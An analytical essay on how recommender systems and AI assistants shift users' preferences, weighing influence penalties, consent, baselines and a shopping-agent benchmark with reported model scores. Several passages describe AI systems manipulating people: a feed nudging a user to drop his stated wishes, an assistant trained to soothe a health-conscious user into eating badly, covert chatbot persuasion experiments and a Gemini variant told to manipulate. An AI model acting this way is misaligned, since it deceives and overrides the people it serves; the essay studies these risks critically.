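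Averaging before measuring the distance creates a more serious gap. Suppose a policy is equally likely to move an undecided viewer half a unit to the left or to the right. His average position is the same as before, so *Δ* is zero and the policy stays within both caps, although it is certain to make him more partisan. Measuring the distance for each outcome and then averaging would close this gap.

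The conditions on kind do more to separate help from manipulation:

- **Later endorsement:** the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their preferences at the end of the period, must stay below a set level.
- **Accurate beliefs:** the expected error in any factual belief that shapes the person's preferences must not grow from one step to the next.
- **Coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
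- **Open options:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should favour policies that leave them free to decide later.

The condition on beliefs is the easiest to illustrate. One measure Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a boot is waterproof, and it isn't. Her error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. A misleading advertisement that raises her estimate to 80% increases the error to 0.64, so the condition forbids it. An accurate description that lowers her estimate to 5% reduces the error to 0.0025, so it is allowed. The advertisement moves her estimate twice as far, but the condition would forbid even a small increase, because any increase makes her estimate less accurate.

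Because the condition measures beliefs, it can also catch deception by true statements. Carroll and colleagues gave the example in 2023 of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. Each report is true, but your estimate of the danger becomes less accurate. But the condition does not cover an endless feed of amusing clips that wastes someone's evening without misinforming them.

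Kanwal and Tran call their conditions meta-preferences, which is slightly misleading. Ashton and Franklin use the word for what a particular user wants to want, but in Kanwal and Tran's approach a designer writes the conditions for everyone. The budget would still apply to a user who is happy to let a music service transform her tastes.

The proposal is a formal sketch with no values for its caps. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure regret and factual error. They ran no simulation, so nobody knows how much the conditions together would reduce usefulness.

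### What clicks leave out

To limit the wrong kind of influence, a system needs information about what people want to want. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that present recommenders mostly rely on signals that can't provide it. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires and second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Brown holds that acting on desires we want to have is part of being ourselves.

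Suppose someone skips one video and watches a second for twelve seconds. Brown lists six possible explanations. She may enjoy videos like the second and want more. She may have found it eye-catching but have no preference between the two. She may think it a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want something else. Her spouse may have started talking to her. Or she may have watched it out of hatred. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that gives viewing time a positive weight. A system using this formula would tend to show her more videos like the second in all six cases.

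Brown cites an experiment on self-imposed limits as evidence that people often act against their second-order desires. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used an app to record the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. Some participants could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the experiment ended. The group's use of web browsers and five social media and video apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The researchers estimate with an economic model that self-control problems account for 31% of use.

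This is strong evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because the experiment measured time spent, including time in browsers, rather than what people saw. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which Allcott and colleagues think made the effect larger. People also varied widely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they used their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Designers who assumed that everyone wanted protection from their own clicks would be wrong about a large minority.

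Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both from a person's responses to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The results below are for the 2,504 participants whose actual and ideal recommendations differed.

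| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Clicks fell by nearly a quarter, while the amount that people said they would pay for the service rose by about 19%. Whether the recommender became less useful therefore depends on which measure counts as usefulness. The experiment also qualifies Brown's argument, because behaviour helped to predict people's ideal preferences only after the researchers had asked hundreds of people what those were.

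One article is a small test, and people may overstate how much good a worthy article did them. The same problem may affect *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), in which young adults found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying than feeds based on behaviour, but also more socially appropriate. Some of them may have been describing the feed they would like others to see them using.

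### Changing what people want to want

Ashton and Franklin raise the most obvious objection themselves. A recommender that needs a user's approval before changing his tastes could influence whether he approves. Suppose he has asked for fewer gaming videos. The system could show him cheerful clips about how games sharpen the mind until he withdraws the request, and then, with his full consent, fill his feed with games.

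Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences change more slowly than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. This is plausible, but the examples don't show how a feed could affect meta-preferences over several years, a question Ashton and Franklin leave open.

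A designer can also give the recommender no credit for changes in meta-preferences, as Farquhar and colleagues do for delicate parts of the user state. Even without that step, slower change makes manipulation less rewarding for the system. If having to win approval first doubles what a system must give up to change a user, the system needs twice as long to gain from the change.

Holding someone to their original wishes also has a drawback. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorsed at the start. If those views included unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would encourage them, even if the client would later have come to question them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because by then the chatbot may have strengthened his original view. The best compromise is probably to ask users at intervals, away from the service,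 and keep their answers. An auditor could then check whether users of one platform were dropping their objections faster than other people. These checks would not stop a slow campaign to change what people want to want, but they would make one much easier to notice.

### Approval that the influence produced

Kanwal and Tran judge the whole period by the preferences a person has at the end. Later endorsement is an attractive test because people often learn what is good for them only by trying it. But the recommender helped to form those final preferences, so the test would count Bob the believer's delight with his conspiracy videos in the recommender's favor.

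Carroll and colleagues give a less extreme case. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns in training that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is sincerely satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them.

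Kanwal and Tran can answer that endorsement is only one of their conditions. If Alice feels at ease because she now underestimates the risk to her health, the assistant fails another condition, because it has made her beliefs less accurate. Bob's videos fail that condition too. A designer could also require the user's approval beforehand, which Alice explicitly refused to give. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues similarly suggested that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they changed.

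These additions deal with most of the alarming examples, but some cases are harder to judge. Someone with no earlier opinion about celebrity gossip might come to love it through her feed, believe nothing false and say she is glad. Her approval may show that she found a harmless pleasure, or only that the feed succeeded in influencing her.

Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period of time instead of at one moment. Including a break from the service in that period would help, though habits fade slowly. In another part of the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people for three weeks to use the apps less. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and by 12 minutes in the next three. If a feed's effects on taste last as long, someone asked after a two-week break would still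 answer partly under its influence.

### The trouble with asking

Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation" and cite the finding that people prefer a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. A platform that profits from a change could word its consent question to encourage agreement. Even a neutral explanation can affect behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers gave people slightly different descriptions of how the same recommender learned their preferences. People's behaviour changed a good deal, so a click no longer indicated quite the same thing about what they wanted.

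A user's consent can also be poor evidence that the decision was hers. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a system that seems caring can frame and repeat an option until it feels like the user's own choice and she agrees to it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that people who consent to AI training on their data may authorise systems that later narrow their choices in ways they could not have foreseen.

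The best reply is that not asking is no more neutral, because a platform that never asks still shapes its users, based on clicks that fit six different explanations. An imperfect question at least gives people a chance to object. The platform could also let an outside body write the questions, vary the wording to see whether it affects the answers, and ask about broad kinds of change, such as more extreme politics or more time online in the evening, rather than single items.

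Whether people will put up with being asked about their preferences depends partly on design. Brown notes that many users see no value in the controls that platforms already provide. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) put the questions into the feed. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts occasionally asks whether a video fits a preference the user has stated, or suggests a new preference after the user dislikes a clip, and then adjusts the feed. In a ten-day study with 15 people, those who got the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. About 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in the other group, and both groups found the extension about equally easy to use.

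The study was tiny and short, and prompts that suggest preferences also influence users. Still, the results suggest that much of the burden comes from users having to remember and find the settings.

Another drawback of asking users what they want is that some don't yet know. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the services had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have had that prompt. Brown suggests that a recommender could point out the pattern and ask whether she wants more.

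That question would also have influenced House, but openly, and she could have said no. It would also need to give the real reason for the recommendation. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must behave like one, and distances herself from her relatives. The system actually chose the posts because of where she lives. An accurate explanation might have prevented the estrangement without removing any posts.

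## First disputed question: can one penalty weight separate help from manipulation?

Rules about consent and accurate beliefs require information that most platforms don't collect. A weighted penalty is easier to apply because it needs only two numbers for each recommendation: the measured gain and the shift in the user. A small invented model shows when those two numbers are enough to favour help over manipulation.

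### Two options and one weight

Suppose a video app can show a hiker either an explanation of boot width or a series of clips about tourists behaving badly on mountain paths. The explanation helps her choose boots that fit. The clips make her angry, and the anger keeps her watching. The app scores each option as its measured gain minus the weight *λ* times its shift, then picks the highest-scoring option. Showing nothing scores zero.

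In Case A, the explanation gains 3 and shifts her by 0.6, while the clips gain 8 and shift her by 0.8. The scores are:

- explanation: 3 − 0.6*λ*
- clips: 8 − 0.8*λ*

The clips score above zero at any weight below 10, and the explanation only at weights below 5. The clips score higher than the explanation until the weight reaches 25, where both score −12 and showing nothing is better. The app therefore shows the clips if the weight is below 10 and nothing if it is above 10, so no weight makes it choose the explanation.

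In Case B, the explanation is the same, but the clips gain 3.5 and shift her by 1.4. The explanation now overtakes the clips at a weight of 0.625 and stays above zero until the weight reaches 5. Any weight between those two values works.

The general condition takes a few lines. Let help have gain *g₁* and shift *s₁*, let manipulation have gain *g₂* and shift *s₂*, and suppose that manipulation has the higher gain. Help beats doing nothing when *λ < g₁/s₁*. It beats manipulation when *λ(s₂ − s₁) > g₂ − g₁*, which is possible only if manipulation also has the larger shift. A suitable weight must therefore satisfy

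*(g₂ − g₁)/(s₂ − s₁) < λ < g₁/s₁*

Such a weight exists only if the left side is smaller than the right, which simplifies to

*g₁/s₁ > g₂/s₂*

For one penalty weight to separate help from manipulation, help must yield more measured gain per unit of shift than manipulation does. The explanation yields 5 per unit in both cases, while the clips yield 10 in Case A and 2.5 in Case B.

So the dilemma exists in Case A but not in Case B, although the explanation is equally useful in both. Which case a platform is in depends on what it counts as gain and what it counts as shift, so an argument about penalties in general can't settle the question.

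### What happens when engineers tune the weight

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) analyses the same formula for AI systems in general, penalising any important change to the world. It discusses the tuning method described earlier, which starts with a high weight and gradually lowers it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) also suggests this method, after experiments in small simulated worlds.

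As the penalty weight falls, the first option to score above zero is the one with the most gain per unit of shift. In Case B, that is the explanation, once the weight drops just below 5. In Case A, it is the clips, once the weight drops just below 10. An engineer who looked only at the gain would then conclude that the weight was right. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that there might be no safe range of weights, as in Case A.

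*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight automatically as bad outcomes come in, with a guarantee on how often they occur in the long run. In Case A, such a method could keep the clips rare, but it would do so by showing nothing most of the time. It also needs someone to recognise the bad outcomes.

Raising the weight can even replace help with manipulation. The jazz listener and the political viewer described earlier shifted from their initial tastes by 0.8 and 0.35 per item, respectively. If a service had to choose between two such changes in the same person, jazz would score 0.9 − 0.8*λ* and partisan posts would score 0.75 − 0.35*λ*. The service would choose jazz with no penalty, but partisan posts once the weight *λ* exceeds one third.

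### Other rules that use the same two numbers

A hard limit can separate help from manipulation even when no penalty weight can. In Case A, if the app may not show anything that shifts the hiker by more than 0.7, it can only show the explanation or do nothing, and the explanation gains more.

The difference has a known mathematical reason. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the theorem that a weighted sum can find every efficient compromise between several goals if the possible results form a convex shape. Otherwise, it may miss some. In Case A, a straight line from doing nothing to the clips passes through a gain of 6 at a shift of 0.6, and the explanation, with a gain of 3, lies below that line.

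*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies in which no weighting selects the middle one, although another scoring rule finds all three. That rule scores each option by its largest shortfall from an ideal. For the hiker, the ideal is a gain of 8 with no shift. If one unit of shift counts as 10 points, the explanation falls short by 5 on gain and 6 on shift, so its largest shortfall is 6. The clips fall short by 8 on shift, and doing nothing falls short by 8 on gain, so the rule selects the explanation.

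The hard limit has a loophole if it applies to averages. An app could show the clips seven times out of eight and nothing the eighth time. Its average shift would be 0.7, which complies with the limit, and its average gain would be 7, more than twice the gain from the explanation. The influence budget from Kanwal and Tran has the same loophole.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another repair, capping the gain at a level the system can reach fairly easily. If nothing in Case A can gain more than 3, the clips score 3 − 0.8*λ*, and any weight between 0 and 5 selects the explanation. The cap has to be below 4 to work, so the designer needs to know roughly how much a helpful recommendation gains.

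None of these rules works if the clips gain 8 and shift the hiker by only 0.5. The clips then have more gain and less shift than the explanation, so any rule that rewards gain and penalizes shift must rank them higher.

| Clips' gain | Clips' shift | Weights that select the explanation | Hard limits that select it |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.625 to 5 | From 0.6 up to 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | None | From 0.6 up to 0.8 |
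| 8 | 0.5 | None | None |

### Replacing clicks with considered satisfaction

The gain of 8 in Case A is a count of clicks. Suppose the app instead asks people a week later how glad they are to have seen each item, and the explanation scores 4 and the clips score 1 on the same scale. The explanation then wins without a penalty and at any penalty weight up to about 6.7.

A company would probably mix the two measures. If satisfaction makes up a share *q* of the gain and clicks make up the rest, the explanation gains 3 + *q* and the clips gain 8 − 7*q*. A suitable weight exists only when *q* is above 0.48. Above 0.625, the explanation has the higher gain, so the app would choose it without a penalty. The penalty therefore changes the app's choice only when *q* is between 0.48 and 0.625, and even then only a narrow range of weights works. At an even mix, the weight has to be between 5 and about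 5.8.

These numbers are invented, but the two measures do conflict in practice. When Khambatta and colleagues recommended news articles based on people's ideals, clicks fell and readers felt better off. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the wider literature, considers forbidding actions that have high impact and low or very uncertain value. Such a rule would forbid recommending the clips only if "value" meant something other than clicks.

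Better measurement of gain looks more promising to me than a better weight would be—

at least in this model, where a change in what counts as gain did what no weight could do. It does rely on the clips not having changed how she answers the survey.

### One explanation under three baselines

The size of the shift depends on how we measure it, as much as the size of the gain does. Suppose the 0.6 in Case A comes from a 0-to-1 scale of how much the hiker cares about boot width, and that she went from 0.1 before the explanation to 0.7 after it. On a similar scale for anger, the clips took her from 0.1 to 0.9.

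Those shifts are measured from her initial state. On a random feed, she would have learned little about boots and reached 0.2 on width, but she would have seen many angry clips and reached 0.5 on anger. Without the app, she would have gone to a shop, where an assistant would have measured her feet and brought her to 0.6 on width, and her anger would have stayed at 0.1.

| Baseline | Shift from the explanation | Shift from the clips | Weights that select the explanation |
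|---|---:|---:|---|
| No change | 0.6 | 0.8 | None |
| Random feed | 0.5 | 0.4 | None |
| No recommender | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 7.1 to 30 |

The explanation is the same video each time and has the same effect on the same person. If the baseline is no change, a hard limit would still work. If the baseline is the random feed, even a hard limit fails, because the explanation now has the larger shift. If the baseline is no recommender, a wide range of weights works. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a random feed could stand in for having no recommender, but here the two baselines give opposite results.

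An experiment with real people shows a similar effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked with a voice chatbot about whether something had gone too far or not far enough, and rated their opinion on a scale from −5 to 5. Compared with a control group, a chatbot arguing for "not far enough" moved opinions by −0.96, and one arguing for "too far" moved them by 0.38. But a chatbot that argued for neither side also moved them, by −0.37. Measured against that neutral chatbot instead, the effects are −0.59 and 0.75, so the "too far" effect, which had looked much smaller, is now larger. The difference in size between the two is within the experiment's uncertainty, but the original gap has clearly gone.

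A designer must also decide what kind of difference from the baseline to count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares several measures in simulated worlds. One depends only on whether the system can still return to the baseline. When an agent has to push a box out of its way, this measure gives the maximum penalty whether the agent pushes the box aside or jams it in a corner, since neither leaves things exactly as they were. The hiker can't unlearn what she knows about width, so a measure like this could give the explanation and the clips the same shift, and the clips would then score higher because their gain is larger.

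Another measure in that paper counts only the options an action removes. The explanation removes none, since the hiker can still buy narrow boots, so its shift would be zero. If the clips kept their shift of 0.8, every weight above 6.25 would select the explanation. A related measure counts new abilities as well as lost ones, which would penalise the explanation for making her better at choosing boots. *Calibrating Conservatism* argues for counting both, because doing so helps avoid giving a system reasons to manipulate. Counting a person's options is also much harder than counting the squares a box can reach.

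The timing of the measurement matters too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If the hiker's anger faded to 40% of its original level while her knowledge of boots lasted, the shift measured after a month would be 0.32 from the clips and 0.6 from the explanation. The penalty would then be larger for the explanation because she remembered what she learned.

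### Eight weeks of covert argument and one open conversation

The largest shifts need not be the most manipulative ones. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered field experiment, meaning that they published their plan in advance. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the view the person had started with.
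- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, this amounts to about 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

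A penalty on effect size would therefore be largest for the open conversation. If each kind of persuasion earned a company 1 point and the penalty were measured in standard deviations, any weight between about 2.8 and 29 would rule out the open conversation but allow the covert campaign. The choice of scale also matters, because the open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large as the covert campaign's in standard deviations and about 21 times as large in percentage points.

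Most people would object more to the covert campaign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that scrutiny by deceiving them. Someone in an open conversation knows the chatbot is trying to change her mind and can argue back. But a chatbot that is open about trying to persuade her can still be dishonest by giving false reasons.

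A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people also suggests that the size of a shift is a poor sign of manipulation. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers told one version of Gemini to manipulate people, and it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. Another version, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive, used such tactics in 8.8%. It still shifted some people's beliefs, and the researchers found no clear relationship between how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded.

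The covert effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, rather than because covert arguments are weak. The chatbot had to wait until the policy was relevant to the conversation, whereas a feed chooses the subject and could return to the same policy every day. But a feed can't answer a person's objections, so the result of 1 percentage point is neither an upper nor a lower bound for recommenders. It isn't negligible, since a shift of that size among 10 million users would put about 100,000 more people on the other side of the question.

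### Whether clicks can reveal a shift

Velez and colleagues measured attitudes directly, but a recommender usually observes only behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

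Suppose a type of video satisfies a viewer 40% of the time, but he remembers half of the disappointing ones as good. The videos then seem good to him 70% of the time. An unbiased viewer who learned in the same way, but was actually satisfied 70% of the time, would make each sequence of choices with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that every user with a fixed bias of this sort has an unbiased counterpart who behaves identically, so collecting more data doesn't help tell them apart. In their simulations, the best classifiers identified the biased user half the time, no better than guessing, even with 800 choices to work from.

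An influence penalty could miss a feed that turns an accurate judge of videos into a biased one, because the records might look as though the videos had improved. A user model that attributed the change to better videos would detect no shift in the user.

The theorem covers only a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. A platform can also learn more from an experiment than from observation alone. It could randomly assign people to two feeds that draw on the same videos, then offer both groups an identical menu. If the groups' choices differ, better videos can't be the explanation.

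The experiment still wouldn't show whether people's preferences had changed or they had only learned something, which matters if the penalty covers only preferences.

Biechy and colleagues show that an active test can detect confirmation bias. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the test separated the two types well after 16 rounds if the observer could force the user's choices, and after 27 if it couldn't. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes to run such a test. The test also reveals nothing with some fixed biases.

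Surveys avoid some of these problems, but they work much better for groups than for individuals. If the 3,160 participants in the persuasion experiment were split evenly, each group had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. That is larger than the covert effect, so researchers would need to adjust for participants' initial attitudes to have much chance of detecting it. A penalty used in training needs an estimate for every recommendation to every user, which no survey could supply. Those estimates would have to come from a model of the user, which relies on assumptions about what a click means.

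## Second disputed question: how much of a recommender's help consists in changing the user?

A model of the user can measure a shift in someone's preferences only by comparing them with earlier ones, and a shopper often has none yet. She may know that she wants hiking boots for under $150 and have no other preferences. If she forms her views while she shops, a recommender that helps her form them has changed her, and an influence penalty may apply to that help.

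### Preferences that people form while choosing

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic reviews experiments which suggest that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. He and a colleague ran one in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

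If people had a settled ranking of the two bets, their answers to both questions should have matched it. Later experiments traced most of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, probably because a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. Two economists set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Slovic uses the example of a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them," to suggest that people may not have a preference until they are asked for one.

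The effect disappeared in market experiments where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost heavily when their choices were inconsistent. People probably have more settled preferences about coffee they buy every week than about boots they buy every five years. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and form them to suit the task.

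This complicates any penalty that uses initial tastes as its baseline. Two surveys taken on the same morning could give different initial tastes, so the measured shift would depend on which survey the designer used.

### Three changes a recommender can cause

A recommender can change a shopper in at least three ways. She may learn that a particular boot exists. She may learn that a feature matters, for instance that boots come in different widths and she needs a wide one. Or she may come to like something new, such as the steep, rocky paths she used to avoid.

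A shopper's purchases can look the same whether she has learned about a feature or acquired a taste. Suppose she gives boot A 8 points and boot B 6 for price and colour combined, so she prefers A. Then she reads about width. A would pinch her feet, so she gives it 1 point for width, while B would fit and gets 9. She now prefers B, by 15 points to 9. A user model built only from her choices would record a change of taste, although her feet were always wide and she never wanted boots that pinch.

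Some of a recommender's help barely changes the user. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products*, name three ways a shopping recommendation might work: showing products of higher value, giving more information about products, or making the website easier to navigate. A link to boots that a shopper already had in mind saves her time without changing her.

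### Finding films and learning about them

The MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues separates hearing of a film from learning something about it. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would have ranked highest and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films from the second appeared only in surveys asking how good the user expected them to be, which brought the films to mind without recommending them. The third group got neither treatment.

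Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. Asking about a film in a survey raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the figure by 1.8. Bringing a film to mind therefore accounts for about a ninth of the recommendation's effect. Much of the rest seems to come from what people learned. A recommendation made them far more likely to open the film's details page, and it moved their expectations towards the site's prediction when they had been unsure about the film. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the study, reports that this learning mattered most for less experienced consumers. This comparison may somewhat overstate the role of information, since a survey question is probably a weaker reminder than a place among the site's recommendations.

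In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to a far larger set of records, from two million American Netflix users, and checked it against a randomised experiment. They estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if recommendations were random, by 12% if Netflix recommended whatever is most popular, and by 4% if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade ago. Most viewing would continue even with random recommendations, partly because people can search and can carry on with a series they have started.

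They also compared a typical user's chance of watching a title that Netflix recommends to them with an average user's chance of watching it when Netflix doesn't recommend it to them. About 51% of the gap would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already lean towards the title. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation has on anybody. The remaining 42% arises because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses to show them to. So about six sevenths of what the recommendation adds depends on choosing the right person.

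This suggests that a film service could remain useful without giving anyone a new taste, as long as it could tell people about films that suit their existing tastes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Netflix model infers current tastes from viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

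An online experiment by Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) comes closer to measuring benefit. Ratings helped consumers choose the better product when they agreed on which one it was. When their tastes differed, ratings did not make them better off, but algorithmic recommendations did. Good matches seem to help people a lot even when their tastes don't change.

### What a shopper needs before she can answer

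Films are fairly easy to judge from a description, but products with unfamiliar technical features are harder. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) ask how an AI shopping agent can help people who don't know which features to care about. They too use hiking boots as an example. A beginner who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, can't tell the agent what depth she wants.

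Their model of such a shopper, CoPref, assumes that she would be happiest with one particular item, *x\**, and that her preferred value for each feature is the value *x\** has. At turn *t* of the conversation, though, she has views only on a set of features *Sₜ*, which starts small and grows when the agent mentions a feature in a way that lets her form a view on it. Which way works depends on the kind of feature, and the kinds come from the economics of information.

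| Kind of feature | Clothing example | What lets her form a view | Number per shopper: clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search | Type of garment | A question | 6.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Experience | A printed slogan | Seeing examples | 21.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Credence | Type of fabric | A technical explanation | 9.1 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

The averages come from the simulated shoppers described below. Examples and explanations also work for search features, but a question alone doesn't work for the other two kinds. The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. A tailor, for example, could answer a question about viscose straight away.

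Saracay and colleagues tried the idea on 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, they saw a question about one feature, such as material or neckline. They could answer it, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Anyone who asked for help received it and then saw the question again.

Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations at some point. Participants stated a preference after 85% of the requests for examples and 75% of the requests for explanations. Some of the other requests may also have helped, because a person who looked at the examples and decided that she didn't care counted as not having formed a preference.

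The study supports the claim that people need different kinds of help with different features. It is weaker evidence that the help caused the preferences. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question twice without giving help in between, so some participants might have come up with an answer anyway. They also did not check whether participants still held their new preferences a week later. They recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30.

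### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test of how well AI agents serve shoppers who behave as CoPref describes. It has 100 simulated shoppers for clothes, 100 for films and 100 for books, all based on real people's purchase or rating records. Each shopper's right item, *x\**, is the last garment the real person bought, or the last film or book they rated at least 4 out of 5.

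The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue of about 27,000 to 39,000 items and writes a report recommending five of them. The shopper is played by a language model that knows only the preferences formed so far, and she picks one of the five. The pair succeeds only if she picks *x\**, so an agent can fail by not finding the item or by leaving her unable to recognise it.

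When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the shopper's complete preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. With shoppers who had to form their preferences, its success rate after five turns was 27.6%, and no model exceeded 56% with such shoppers in any of the three catalogues.

| Model | Share of preferences formed (average) | Success: clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
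| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, helped shoppers form the most preferences and did best on films and books. The larger models tended to end conversations early and focus on searching. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. None of the models volunteered technical explanations, so no shopper formed a view on a credence feature. Newer models may well do better.

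Two changes to the set-up show that the problem lay in what shoppers were told about the items, and that giving the model their past choices did not make up for it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete lists of features, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. When they instead gave it the shopper's purchase or rating history, the rate fell to 24%.

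### What a ban on informing would cost

If a designer applied the strict constraint on influence to everything the shopper knows, the agent could not teach her anything through examples or explanations. It could still ask about search features, but these make up only about 17% of the relevant features for clothes and 9 or 10% for films and books. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when shoppers could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for most features. These results suggest that an agent that couldn't inform people would lose much of its value in this setting.

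The simulation doesn't show how large the loss would be in real shops. Saracay and colleagues gave each simulated shopper starting preferences that fell just short of identifying the right item, so every shopper needed to learn or say something more. They also sorted features into the three kinds using statistics on past choices, without asking anyone, and this produced some odd results. All 100 clothes shoppers need to see examples before they can say whether they want something waterproof, and all 100 readers need an explanation before they can name an author they like. Real people surely need less help than that. In other respects the simulated shoppers are easier to help than real ones, since one example is always enough for them to decide what they want and they never change their minds.

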